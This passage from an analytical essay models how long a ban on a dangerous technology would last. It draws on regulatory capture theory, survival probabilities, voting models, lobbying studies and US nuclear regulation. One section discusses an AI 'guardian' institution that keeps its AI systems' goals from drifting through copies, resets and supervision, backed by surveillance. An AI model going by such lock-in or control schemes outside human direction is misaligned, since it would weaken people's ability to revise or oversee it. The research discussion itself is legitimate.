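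Stigler made the problem worse by advising economists to infer the purpose of a policy from its effects. Carpenter objects that this is a mistake in logic, because established firms can benefit from a policy without having captured the regulator. A regulator who has dealt with a firm for years knows more about it and may reasonably trust it more than a newcomer. An amendment body that gave its first exemption to the largest and best-documented laboratory might likewise be acting on what it knows about that laboratory, without having been captured.

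In his own defence of the theory, Peltzman now distinguishes creating or abolishing regulation from running it day to day. He says industries often resist new regulation and fail, but once it exists they play a prominent part in how agencies run it, because they know the details and follow them constantly. He admits that economists still have no good theory of why regulation begins or ends. For a technology ban, the theory therefore gives most reason to worry about technical revision, where the same few officials and companies would deal with thresholds and definitions year after year. It is much less useful for predicting repeal, which would depend on events and public attention.

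## Theory: whether repeated attempts must succeed in the end

Tullock's lottery describes a single contest between builders and the public. A real ban would face such contests year after year, which is the basis for the strongest argument that it must eventually fall. Would-be builders can try again after every loss. However small their chance in any one year, they need to succeed only once, because it may be impossible to recall a dangerous technology after somebody has released it.

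People have long argued the same way about nuclear war. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, describes deterrence as a gamble that countries always ready to launch a nuclear war will never do so. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow concluded in 1960 that a nuclear war within a decade was certain, as the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* (2022). Snow was wrong, but that doesn't refute the general argument, which sets no date.

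Repetition helps people who want a change. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied 1,640 local referendums on preserving open land in the United States between 1988 and 2012. They compared places where a first proposal narrowly failed with places where one narrowly passed, since luck largely decides such close votes. After a narrow failure, municipalities on average held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than after a narrow success. Second attempts succeeded about half the time. Builders of a dangerous technology could not expect the same odds, because these campaigners had almost won already and were asking for money for parks and farmland. But the builders would still have good reason to try again after a narrow defeat.

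### What the yearly chances add up to

The yearly chance of loosening is the probability that an amendment body loosens a ban in a given year, if the ban is still in force when the year begins. If this chance is a constant p, the ban lasts n years with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century if p is 1%, and a 90% chance if p is 0.1%. In both cases, the chance of survival approaches zero as the period gets longer.

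If the yearly chance falls over time, the ban may do much better.

| Yearly chance in year t | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% divided by t | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% divided by t² | 98% | 98% | 98% |

A ban whose yearly chances of failing are independent and all below one is certain to fail eventually if and only if those chances add up to infinity. For example, a ban whose chance of failing in year t is 1% divided by t must eventually fail, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly. If the chance is instead 1% divided by t², the ban will probably last forever, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

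The proof of the rule uses the fact that 1 − p is never more than e⁻ᵖ. The chance that a ban survives every year is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of its yearly chances of failure. If that sum is infinite, the chance of survival is zero. If the sum is finite, the chances of failure after some year add up to less than a half. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so a ban that reaches that year will more likely than not last for ever. It has some chance of reaching that year, since no earlier failure was certain.

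In his essay, reprinted in the Oman Observer, Nye quotes a similar calculation about nuclear war by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of war is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of its previous level, the total chance that war ever happens is about 5%, because the yearly chances add up to 1% / (1 − 0.8).

Being able to keep trying therefore does not guarantee success. The yearly chance of success must also not shrink too quickly, and the argument from repetition gives no reason to expect that. If the yearly chance never falls below some fixed level, even one in a million, the ban is certain to fail eventually. In practice, how long that takes matters. A ban whose chance of failing in year t is 1% divided by t is also certain to fail, but it would take about 10³⁰ years for the cumulative chance of failure to reach 50%.

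A ban's record of success is limited evidence about its yearly chance of failure. In a later chapter, Hellman compares 66 years without nuclear war to 66 coin tosses that all came up tails, which makes the probability of heads hard to estimate. If a technology ban had lasted 66 years, we could be fairly sure that its yearly chance of failure had not been as high as 5%, because a ban that weak would survive that long only 3% of the time. But a ban with a 1% yearly chance of failure would last 66 years 52% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance would do so 94% of the time. We could not reliably distinguish these two bans after decades of success, although their chances of surviving the next thousand years are very different.

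### Loosening that can be reversed

These calculations treat the first loosening as the end of the ban, but legislators can tighten many rules again. Suppose strict rules have a 2% chance of becoming loose each year, and loose rules an 8% chance of becoming strict. In the long run, loosening and tightening must happen equally often, so the share of time under strict rules multiplied by 2% equals the share under loose rules multiplied by 8%. The rules are then loose a fifth of the time.

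Under these assumptions, industry has an 87% chance of winning at least one loosening in a century, yet the rules are strict four years out of five. Bank regulation has gone through similar cycles of loosening and re-tightening. When rules can be tightened again, how quickly that happens matters more than whether industry ever wins. If the yearly chance of re-tightening rose from 8% to 18%, the rules would be loose a tenth of the time instead of a fifth.

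A dangerous technology may not allow such a recovery. A government can take a drug off the market, but it may be unable to recall a self-spreading organism or a superintelligence. If each year of loose rules brought a 1% chance of an irreversible release, the yearly chance of disaster would average about 0.2% in the example above, and re-tightening the rules quickly would still reduce the risk. If release followed as soon as the rules were loosened, each year under a strict ban would carry a 2% chance of disaster, and re-tightening would come too late to prevent it.

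### When voters expect the ban to fall

Irreversibility also affects how people vote. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to remain in an arrangement or leave. If the electorate chooses to remain, it votes again in the next period, but a decision to leave is final. In each period, some people would gain from leaving and others would lose, and their numbers change with events. The model also fits a ban if remaining means keeping the ban and leaving means loosening it irreversibly.

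If the decisions to leave and to remain were both reversible, a simple majority would work well. When leaving is final, remaining has extra value because it keeps the choice open. Society should then leave only if a large enough majority would gain, and sometimes it should never leave.

Voters may leave anyway because they expect others to do so later. In the model, a person who gains from leaving receives 1 in that period instead of the 0.5 they would get by remaining. They weigh this immediate gain of 0.5 against the future advantage of remaining. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, 43% of people gain from leaving in an average period. If people value each period at 90% of the one before, the paper's formulas put the future advantage of remaining at 0.64 when everyone expects to remain forever, so even those who would gain now vote to remain. The future advantage is only 0.31 when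 everyone expects a vote to leave the first time gainers are a majority, so the gainers do vote to leave and the expectation comes true.

The belief that a ban is bound to fail can therefore help to end it. Someone who wants to build the technology might do as well by persuading governments that everyone will soon have it as by persuading them that it is safe. A high enough vote requirement can remove this danger, because it delays the expected end of the ban and so makes the future under the ban more valuable. In this example, a four-fifths requirement is high enough, but a two-thirds requirement is not.

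### What moves the yearly chance

Several trends could make a ban harder to defend over time. Other inventions could make the forbidden technology more profitable, and falling costs could bring it within reach of more firms and states. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which many actors each have a small chance every year of using a technology that would destroy it. If the civilisation would have even odds of lasting 600 years with a constant number of actors, 1% annual growth in that number reduces the 600 years to about 190. Those actors need nobody's permission, whereas builders under an AI guardian could only lobby to loosen the ban. But the arithmetic would be the same if every new builder added its own chance of persuading the amendment body.

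A successful ban may also undermine its own support. If it prevents every accident, people have nothing to remind them why it exists, but they can still see the profits they forgo. If the yearly chance of loosening starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 years as people forget the danger, it reaches about 3% by the end of a century. The ban then has a 41% chance of lasting the century, compared with 90% if the yearly chance had stayed at 0.1%.

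Laws do not usually become fragile so quickly. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 American state policies put to close referendums since 1900, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Passing a referendum raised the chance that a policy was in place 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. A ban with a constant yearly chance of repeal of about 0.2% would have the same 80% chance of lasting a century. The gap between the two groups closed more slowly in later decades, which suggests that policies tend to become less likely to change over time.

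Freitas-Groff attributes this persistence to declining salience. Once a vote is over, people stop thinking about the policy, and nobody gets round to changing it. This inattention protects a rule if both sides forget about it, but it seems to threaten a technology ban, because would-be builders with billions at stake would not forget. Freitas-Groff also finds less persistence among policies that were likely to attract more interest later. His results are good evidence that defenders of ordinary laws don't face a high constant chance of defeat, but they probably understate the pressure on a ban that blocks a very valuable technology.

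Habit could weaken that pressure. If nobody can build the technology, engineers train for other work and investors put their money elsewhere, so fewer people may have a career or company that depends on loosening the ban. Officials may also come to regard the question as settled. Growing wealth might help too, since in Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), *Existential Risk and Growth*, people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, which can reduce the risk from technology over time. But in an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner, an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

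Safety research offers another way to avoid premature loosening, because a ban may need to last only until people know how to build the technology safely. If the yearly chance of premature loosening is 1%, and the yearly chance that researchers solve the safety problem and the amendment body lifts the ban is 3%, one of these will eventually happen, but the justified loosening will come first three times out of four. If safety research is so slow that the yearly chance of justified loosening is only 0.25%, premature loosening will come first four times out of five. A constant chance of premature loosening therefore doesn't make it inevitable if the ban can end for a good reason first.

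### One crisis can sway every vote

If a ban's chance of surviving each year is known, multiplying those chances gives its chance of lasting. If the chances are uncertain, using their average can be misleading. Suppose a ban is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 1.9% chance of being loosened each year. The average is 1%, which would give the ban a 37% chance of lasting a century, but its actual chance is 53%. Each year the ban survives makes it more likely that its yearly risk is 0.1%, because a ban with the higher risk would be more likely to have been loosened by then.

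Dependence between the members of an amendment body is more dangerous. Suppose a council of fifteen states can raise a threshold with eight votes, and builders have a 10% chance of persuading any given member in a year. If the members decide independently, the chance that at least eight agree is about one in 30,000. If the same event persuades either all of them or none, the chance is one in ten, even though each member is no easier to persuade. The event might be a war, a recession, or a convincing but mistaken proof that the technology is safe. Even requiring 193 governments to agree would offer little protection against something that persuaded them all.

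Nye makes the related point that the likelihood of nuclear war involves both independent and interdependent probabilities. Adding voters protects a ban against bribery and arguments that appeal only to some countries, but a delay is a better defence against a shared panic. If a crisis sways the whole council in one year out of ten, and the rules require a second vote five years later, the chance of passing both votes is only 1%, provided that winning the second would take a new crisis.

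### How long an AI guardian could last

An AI guardian could last much longer than the people who instruct it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

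Such an institution would store its goals digitally, perhaps as whole AI minds that could judge new cases. It would keep copies in many places and use error correction to repair damage. Random errors would corrupt the goals only if they affected a majority of copies in the same way, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of copies. The institution would also have to prevent its AI systems from changing their goals as they learned. It could reset them often, have less-experienced copies supervise them, and ask fresh copies of the original system to decide difficult cases. If it had uncontested military and economic power, it could use surveillance to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

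Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and resisting attack are solid. They are less certain that people could give AI systems the right goals and keep those goals stable, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. Their claim is also about what is feasible, not what people will choose to build.

An amendment channel greatly reduces how much this durability can protect a ban. Forethought allows for an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting. But if builders can win the vote, they don't need to defeat the guardian. Suppose the guardian has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year and the amendment body has a 1% chance of loosening the ban. The combined chance is about 1.0001%, so even a perfect guardian would hardly improve it. For even odds of lasting a million years,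 the amendment body's yearly chance would have to be more than ten thousand times lower. Error correction also works only if errors are largely independent. The guardian can store copies on different continents so no local accident destroys them all, but the members of an amendment body would all hear about the same crises and could make the same mistake in response.

The amendment body might also permanently give up its powers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, it will probably enter one eventually. The argument from repetition therefore applies to this outcome as well as to loosening. If the yearly chances of irreversible loosening and of the body giving up its powers are both 1%, each is equally likely to come first.

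Moldovanu and Rosar study a voting rule under which remaining also becomes permanent if it wins by a large enough margin. When leaving is never in society's interest and people care enough about the future, the rule removes the outcome in which voters leave because they expect others to. Ordinary legislatures often have no way to make remaining permanent, but a reliable guardian could provide one. However, a permanent ban would also prevent justified loosening, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that a stable institution with poorly chosen, inflexible values could itself be an existential risk.

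### A ban that outlives its reason

Making every change harder does not necessarily prevent premature loosening. In the earlier example, the yearly chance was 1% for premature loosening and 3% for justified loosening. A stricter voting rule that halved both chances would delay both outcomes, but premature loosening would still come first a quarter of the time. Improving those odds requires a procedure that blocks unsafe changes more often than safe ones, such as independent tests that builders must pass before a vote.

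Delay is expensive if the technology has become safe. Suppose the safe technology would be worth $1 trillion a year, and loosening the ban prematurely would cost $1,000 trillion. Keeping the ban ten years too long would then cost $10 trillion, which would be worthwhile only if the caution behind the delay had reduced the chance of premature loosening by more than one percentage point. An amendment body can lift an overlong ban, but too late for patients who died waiting for a cure.

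Moldovanu and Rosar find that setting a voting threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high. As people give more weight to the future, the loss from too low a threshold can grow without limit, while the loss from too high a threshold stays bounded in places where leaving is usually the better choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also favours caution. It considers a planner maximising human welfare who can accept some risk of extinction in return for faster economic growth. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, the planner will accept very little risk, however large the gain in growth.

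Both results depend on the cautious option being reasonably safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that economic stagnation isn't safe if risky technologies already exist, because new technology can reduce their dangers. A ban on one technology is much narrower than stagnation, but the banned technology might be the one that offers protection. Suppose it would reduce the yearly chance of some other catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1% once it was safe. Keeping the ban for another century would then lower humanity's chance of avoiding that catastrophe during the century from 90% to 82%.

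## Statistical studies and experiments on lobbying

Researchers have measured how often lobbyists get existing laws changed and how much their spending helps. Almost all of this work concerns the United States, where a 1995 law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients, their spending and the issues they raise. Nobody can measure the yearly chance that an AI-enforced ban would be loosened, because no such ban exists.

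The influence of lobbyists is hard to measure because they choose which proposals to work on. Their spending will seem more effective than it is if companies spend most on proposals that would pass anyway, and less effective than it is if they spend most where the opposition is strong.

### How often the richer side wins

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the widest study of American lobbying, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues chose organisations at random from disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen. To avoid studying only famous cases, they asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The 98 issues they named ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped everyone who wanted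 the same outcome into a "side", added up each side's resources, and checked what had happened after two years and again after four.

The side with more resources won about half the time. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Across all eight resources compared, including members, former officials and allies in government, the figure ranged from 45% to 56%.

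Existing policy had a much clearer advantage. After two years nothing had changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years nothing had changed on 58. This tendency of existing policy to survive attempts to change it is called status quo bias. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute it partly to a shortage of attention, since most proposals never get onto a busy legislature's agenda, and partly to the number of stages at which opponents can stop a proposal. Defenders of a ban can therefore defeat each attempt to loosen it by winning at a single stage, although builders may need only one success in many years.

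Even so, a policy could survive most attacks and still not last long. Policy changed on 40 of 98 issues in four years, which is equivalent to about a 12% chance of change each year. A ban with that yearly chance would have even odds of lasting a little over five years. A real ban should last longer, because lobbyists were already working on every issue in the sample, and the changes included new spending and stricter rules as well as looser ones. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years, but on only about 15% of the rest in the next two. That fits a yearly chance that falls over time, although lobbyists may simply have been working on issues that were close to a decision.

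Large policy changes outnumbered modest ones by 27 to 13. This fits poorly with Peltzman's model, in which politicians balance the two sides by making small concessions. If a ban behaved like these policies, it might withstand many attempts to loosen it and then be greatly weakened all at once.

### Why money seemed to matter so little

Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless. Rich organisations often shared a side with poor ones, so both got the same result. Telephone companies, for example, paid for a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on calls and recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations that sincerely wanted it abolished. Rich challengers also tended to attract rich opponents. If each side spends more when the other does, the winners' budgets will look much like the losers', even when either side would have done worse by not spending.

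One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. When the challengers were much richer, they obtained some change on five of twelve issues, almost exactly the rate for the whole sample. When the defenders were much richer, policy changed on only one of seven. These are very small numbers, but they suggest that extra resources are more useful for keeping a policy than for changing it.

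The team also compared sides that had similar support within government, ranking them by how rich they were relative to their opponents. Moving from the poorest fifth to the edge of the richest fifth raised challengers' chance of winning some change within two years from 17% to 32%, but the team found no significant effect after four years. The same move raised defenders' chance of keeping existing policy over two years from 76% to 94%.

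The president's administration mattered more than either side's wealth. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, but only a 29% chance if it was. The administration could also help the poorer side win. Drug companies opposed a plan to let manufacturers make cheap generic AIDS medicines for Africa, and they had more resources than the activists who supported it. Congress dropped the plan, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. Someone who wants to build a banned technology might therefore gain more by persuading one powerful government than by outspending safety campaigners.

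Yackee (2010), reviewing the book, criticised the study for containing few analyses that examined several causes at once. The authors think the sample may include too few matters that only agencies handle, because the engineers and lawyers who work on small regulatory questions often don't register as lobbyists. These agency matters most resemble technical revision of a ban.

### Whether the public's wishes count

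Comparisons of organised groups don't show how much the unorganised public matters. Gilens and Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to national policy in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). For each question, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, recorded the positions of powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

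Policies that average citizens liked were somewhat more likely to pass, but average citizens' views had almost no separate effect once Gilens and Page controlled for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. A change had an 18% chance of adoption if one affluent person in five supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. Even changes that the affluent strongly favoured failed more often than not, which again shows status quo bias.

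If this were right, public opposition to a premature loosening would count for little by itself. Critics soon disputed it. Average and affluent citizens usually want the same things, so it is difficult to tell whose wishes the government is following. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test tends to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as the affluent did. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found only 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the affluent got their way on 53% of them.

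Peter Enns made a related objection, that average citizens are well represented if they agree with those who have influence. Gilens replied in 2015 that such "democracy by coincidence" is not enough. His point matters for a ban because affluent and average citizens could disagree about it. Affluent people might own shares in the companies that wanted to build the banned technology, while everyone shared the danger. But the 185 disagreements give little reason to think that the affluent would usually win. The surveys also cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking, and they would be unlikely to ask about a numerical threshold in a technical annex.

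The results on interest groups seem to conflict as well. Gilens and Page drew many of their groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies, and found that the groups' combined position helped to predict policy. Baumgartner and colleagues found that having organisations from the same list on a side made no difference. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that both can be true, because a few entrenched groups may influence which policies pass while the total resources of all the groups cancel out. If so, a builder's established position in a capital city could give it more influence than a sudden increase in its budget.

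### Small effects and large returns

In 1972 Tullock asked why interest groups pay so little for government favours that are worth so much. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder took up the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). American candidates, parties and groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. The paper reviews dozens of earlier studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three quarters of cases, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to move votes in the opposite direction from what donors wanted. The paper concludes that most donors give because they like taking part in politics, rather than as an investment.

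However, contributions are only a small part of what interest groups spend. American groups spent about eight times as much each year on lobbying the federal government as on contributions, according to figures in Baumgartner and colleagues' book.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated the effect of that larger sum. Kang divided 445 bills from 2007 and 2008 into 538 separate energy policies, of which Congress enacted 45. Tracking policies rather than bills matters because a proposal can fail in one bill and pass in another. A tax credit for solar energy, for example, first appeared in an energy bill that failed, then became law as part of the 2008 rescue of the financial industry. Builders might likewise get an exemption from a ban added to an emergency package that few governments would dare to reject.

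Kang grouped the main energy lobbies into four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear power, and renewables) and modelled them as rivals in a contest similar to Tullock's lottery. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.054 percentage points. Yet the average profit from lobbying was between 137% and 152% of the amount spent.

These findings are consistent with each other because the policies are worth so much to those who lobby for them. Suppose a policy is worth $1 billion to a coalition but has almost no chance of passing, and nobody else lobbies on it. Kang's estimates give the following results.

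| Coalition spends | Added chance (percentage points) | Expected gain | Gain minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 | $170,000 | $104,000 |
| $3 million | 0.050 | $500,000 | −$2.5 million |

Spending $66,000 is an excellent investment, although the lobbying will almost certainly fail. Doubling a budget raises its effect by only about 22%, so spending $3 million is a very bad investment. By Kang's formula, the coalition would do best to spend about $42,000. The model also includes a fixed cost of starting to lobby, which makes the smallest budgets less attractive than they look in the table. One possible answer to Tullock's puzzle is that companies spend little because additional money soon stops paying for itself, even though the first dollars pay very well.

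The size of the return depends heavily on the model. Kang could not observe what each coalition spent on a policy or what the policy was worth to it, and inferred both from a model in which coalitions spend until one more dollar would bring back only a dollar. If earlier dollars have more effect than later ones, the average dollar must bring back more than a dollar, before fixed costs. One check gives the inferred values some support. For 27 policies that authorised a specific amount of federal spending, mostly on renewable energy, the average amount was $736 million, close to the model's average value of $770 million for a policy directly concerning renewables.

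Share prices provide separate evidence that lobbying is profitable. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that when Congress tightened its lobbying rules in 2007, shares in firms that lobbied heavily did 0.7% worse than expected over three days and 1.4% worse over 21 days. For a company worth $50 billion, a 1% fall is a loss of $500 million, far more than such a company would normally spend on lobbying.

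### Larger prizes and harder fights

A would-be builder could have far more at stake than the energy companies Kang studied. If a builder stood to gain $100 billion, its best lobbying budget under Kang's formula would be about $27 million, which would add 0.09 percentage points to its chance of success. A builder that spent this much in every two-year Congress for a century would have about a 4.6% chance of winning at least once because of its lobbying. This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since $27 million is more than 90 times what the coal coalition spent on an average policy. But it illustrates how lobbying could be profitable every year while adding only modestly to the risk over a lifetime.

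Lobbying can also matter much more when a decision is close than it does on average. More than 70% of the policies Kang studied never got out of committee, and more money would probably not have saved them. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied a single major proposal, the American climate bill of 2009. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, and Meng and Rode estimated that this lobbying reduced its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. A major proposal to loosen a ban would probably resemble that bill more than an obscure energy subsidy.

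Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the climate bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by its supporters. The literature review *Informational Lobbying* gives 70% confidence to the more general claim that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it. This would favour a ban's defenders, since they would be opposing a proposal to loosen it.

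Kang also estimates that spending against a policy has more effect than spending for it, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because it depends on how likely the policy was to pass. Spending $66,000 against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass would reduce its chance by 0.4 percentage points, more than 20 times what a supporter could add with the same sum. If the policy had only an 8% chance, the same spending would reduce it by about 0.03 points, only twice what a supporter could add. Kang warns that the difference may disappear if the model assumes a different relationship between spending and the odds of passing.

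Kang's contest includes only energy companies and their associations, so it leaves out environmental groups that might have represented a diffuse interest. Kang also takes the list of proposals as given, although lobbyists may have helped write some of them and may have kept others from reaching Congress. The results therefore do not show that policy would have been the same without lobbying.

### Experiments with legislators

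Experiments avoid the problem of lobbyists choosing which issues to work on, because researchers can decide at random whom to approach and what to say. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The prospective attendees were local residents who had donated to political campaigns. Some offices, chosen at random, were told that the attendees were donors, while the others were told only that they were constituents. Senior officials, including members of Congress, made themselves available between three and four times as often when they knew the attendees were donors.

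This is strong evidence that money buys access. The experiment did not test whether a meeting with a donor changes a law. But access alone could be valuable to a builder, especially if the officials it meets have few other sources of technical information.

*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments that tested persuasion directly in two American state legislatures. Lobbyists approached randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers found no effect on support for the lobbyists' proposals. The setting may matter, however. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose and colleagues found that a lobbyist in California won more support by meeting legislators socially than by meeting them in their offices.

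Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to telephone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about a bill against bullying in schools. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Few people oppose action against bullying, so the callers had an easier task than campaigners trying to block a profitable technology. Still, the experiment shows that a few people acting out of conviction can influence legislators, even when none of them would gain much personally.

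A company could profit from lobbying even when experiments find no effect, because the effect could be too small for them to detect. If an approach changed a legislator's chance of supporting a bill by as little as Kang's average, from a starting point of 8%, researchers would need about five million approaches in each group to detect the change reliably, and no legislature is nearly large enough for that.

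These experiments also tested only a meeting, a message or a telephone call. Professional lobbyists spend much of their time helping legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting text and counting votes. Over decades, an industry can also pay for university research, hire former officials and help to elect sympathetic politicians. An official might come to share the industry's outlook even if no single meeting made a difference. To test this by experiment, researchers would have to assign some legislatures to decades of industry pressure and protect others from it.

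### Contests in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test the theory of free riding. Klaus Abbink and colleagues (2010) had participants compete for a prize by spending money on a lottery much like Tullock's, either alone or in groups of four. Each member of the winning group received the same prize, regardless of contribution. Baik's result implies that groups of selfish players should have spent no more than single players.

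Groups spent much more than individuals, and both spent more than the theory predicted. By the end of the experiment, the groups were losing about two and a half times as much as predicted. When members could pay to punish one another, losses rose to nearly nine times the predicted level. People evidently cared about more than their own earnings, perhaps because they wanted to win or felt loyal to their group.

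This result suggests that free riding is weaker than Olson assumed, which is encouraging for defenders of a ban. But weaker free riding would also help an association of builders organize, and a small association resembles these groups of four much more closely than a billion strangers do. The participants also knew exactly what was at stake and had nothing else to attend to, whereas the public would first have to notice that a contest was taking place.

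### Paying someone to speak for the public

A diffuse interest can be organised by paying professionals to represent it. American electricity companies with a local monopoly need permission from a state commission to raise their prices. A company can send lawyers and economists to argue for an increase that would cost each household a few dollars a month, too little for any household to hire its own experts. Most states therefore have a public consumer advocate, which examines the company's figures and argues for lower prices. Taxes or charges on the utilities usually fund the office, so nobody can free ride.

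Most of the evidence suggests that these advocates make a difference. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that American electricity regulators allowed companies lower profits in states with an advocate. Stephen Littlechild (2009) found that Florida's advocate had negotiated settlements with utilities that cut customers' bills by billions of dollars. William Gormley concluded in *The Politics of Public Utility Regulation* (1983) that volunteer groups could influence simple questions, while professional advocates could also influence technical ones. That difference matters for a ban whose thresholds are hard for outsiders to follow.

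States chose whether to create these offices. A state whose voters were already angry about electricity prices might have had both an advocate and stricter regulators, in which case the advocate would deserve only part of the credit. Lower prices are also easier to notice, because they appear on a monthly bill. An advocate who prevented a dangerous exemption would have no savings to show for it, and a government might cut the budget of an office that seemed to achieve nothing.

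The public could afford the advocate, since three cents from each of a billion people would exceed the $27 million that Kang's formula suggests for a builder with $100 billion at stake. To be useful, the advocate would also need to see the builders' test results, have time to challenge a technical revision before it took effect, and be able to appeal. The advocate could also become too friendly with builders, so the amendment body might fund more than one advocate.

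Organised citizens have sometimes competed successfully with business, even without public money. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, the average citizens' group spent about $180,000 on lobbying and the average corporation more than $1 million. Business won nine of its sixteen contests against citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations, and nine of its eleven contests against labour.

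### What carries over to a ban

Status quo bias should help protect a ban already in force. It should protect less against technical revision than against formal amendment, because opponents have fewer chances to stop a technical revision. Where revisions take effect by default, as in Scher and colleagues' agreement, a lack of attention would even help the builders.

The finding that richer sides rarely do better is a less reliable guide to lobbying against a technology ban. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that existing policy already reflects the earlier victories of the wealthy. Banks, for instance, had long before secured a student loan system in which they collected the profits and the government carried the risk, so they only needed to defend it. Those who wanted to build a banned technology would have lost the earlier policy fight completely, so they would have more to gain than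 most of the wealthy groups in the sample. The ban's defenders might also be poorer than usual, unless insurers, a licensed competitor or a public advocate joined them.

The strong influence of the president's administration would probably carry over to an amendment body made up of states, because governments themselves would vote in it. Builders would then do much of their lobbying at home, before any international meeting. Elections could matter as much as lobbying, since a new government might cast its country's vote differently.

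Four years is also a short time compared with how long a ban can last. Lobbyists worked on 62 of the 98 issues before, during and after the two-year period in which the researchers first studied them. Telephone companies failed to persuade Congress to abolish their tax while Baumgartner and colleagues were studying the issue, but *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that the courts and the tax agency partly undid the tax six years later.

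## Case history: nuclear power

Baumgartner and colleagues could follow their issues for only four years. The United States has regulated nuclear reactors for seventy years, which is long enough to test whether a rich industry gradually weakens its regulation. For decades, this did not happen. The rules became much stricter between about 1970 and the mid-1980s, despite objections from utilities and manufacturers, and the broadest loosening began only in the 2020s. A company may build a reactor if it meets the rules, so they are not a ban, but companies that want them loosened are in much the same position as people who want to build a banned technology.

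### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made the country's nuclear weapons, both to promote the new industry and to keep it safe. Strict rules would have discouraged the utilities the AEC was trying to recruit. By the early 1970s this conflict of interest was hard to defend. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the AEC was not properly carrying out environmental law. In hearings that began the next year, some of the agency's experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, publicised their doubts.

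Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, with five commissioners, no more than three of whom could belong to the same party. A separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. President Nixon had wanted a reorganisation partly to speed up energy research during the oil crisis, so the change was not simply a defeat for the industry. But the officials who issued licences no longer had to answer for how many reactors the country built.

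### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no measurable effect on health. President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, which concluded that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in the NRC, even though promotion and regulation had been separated.

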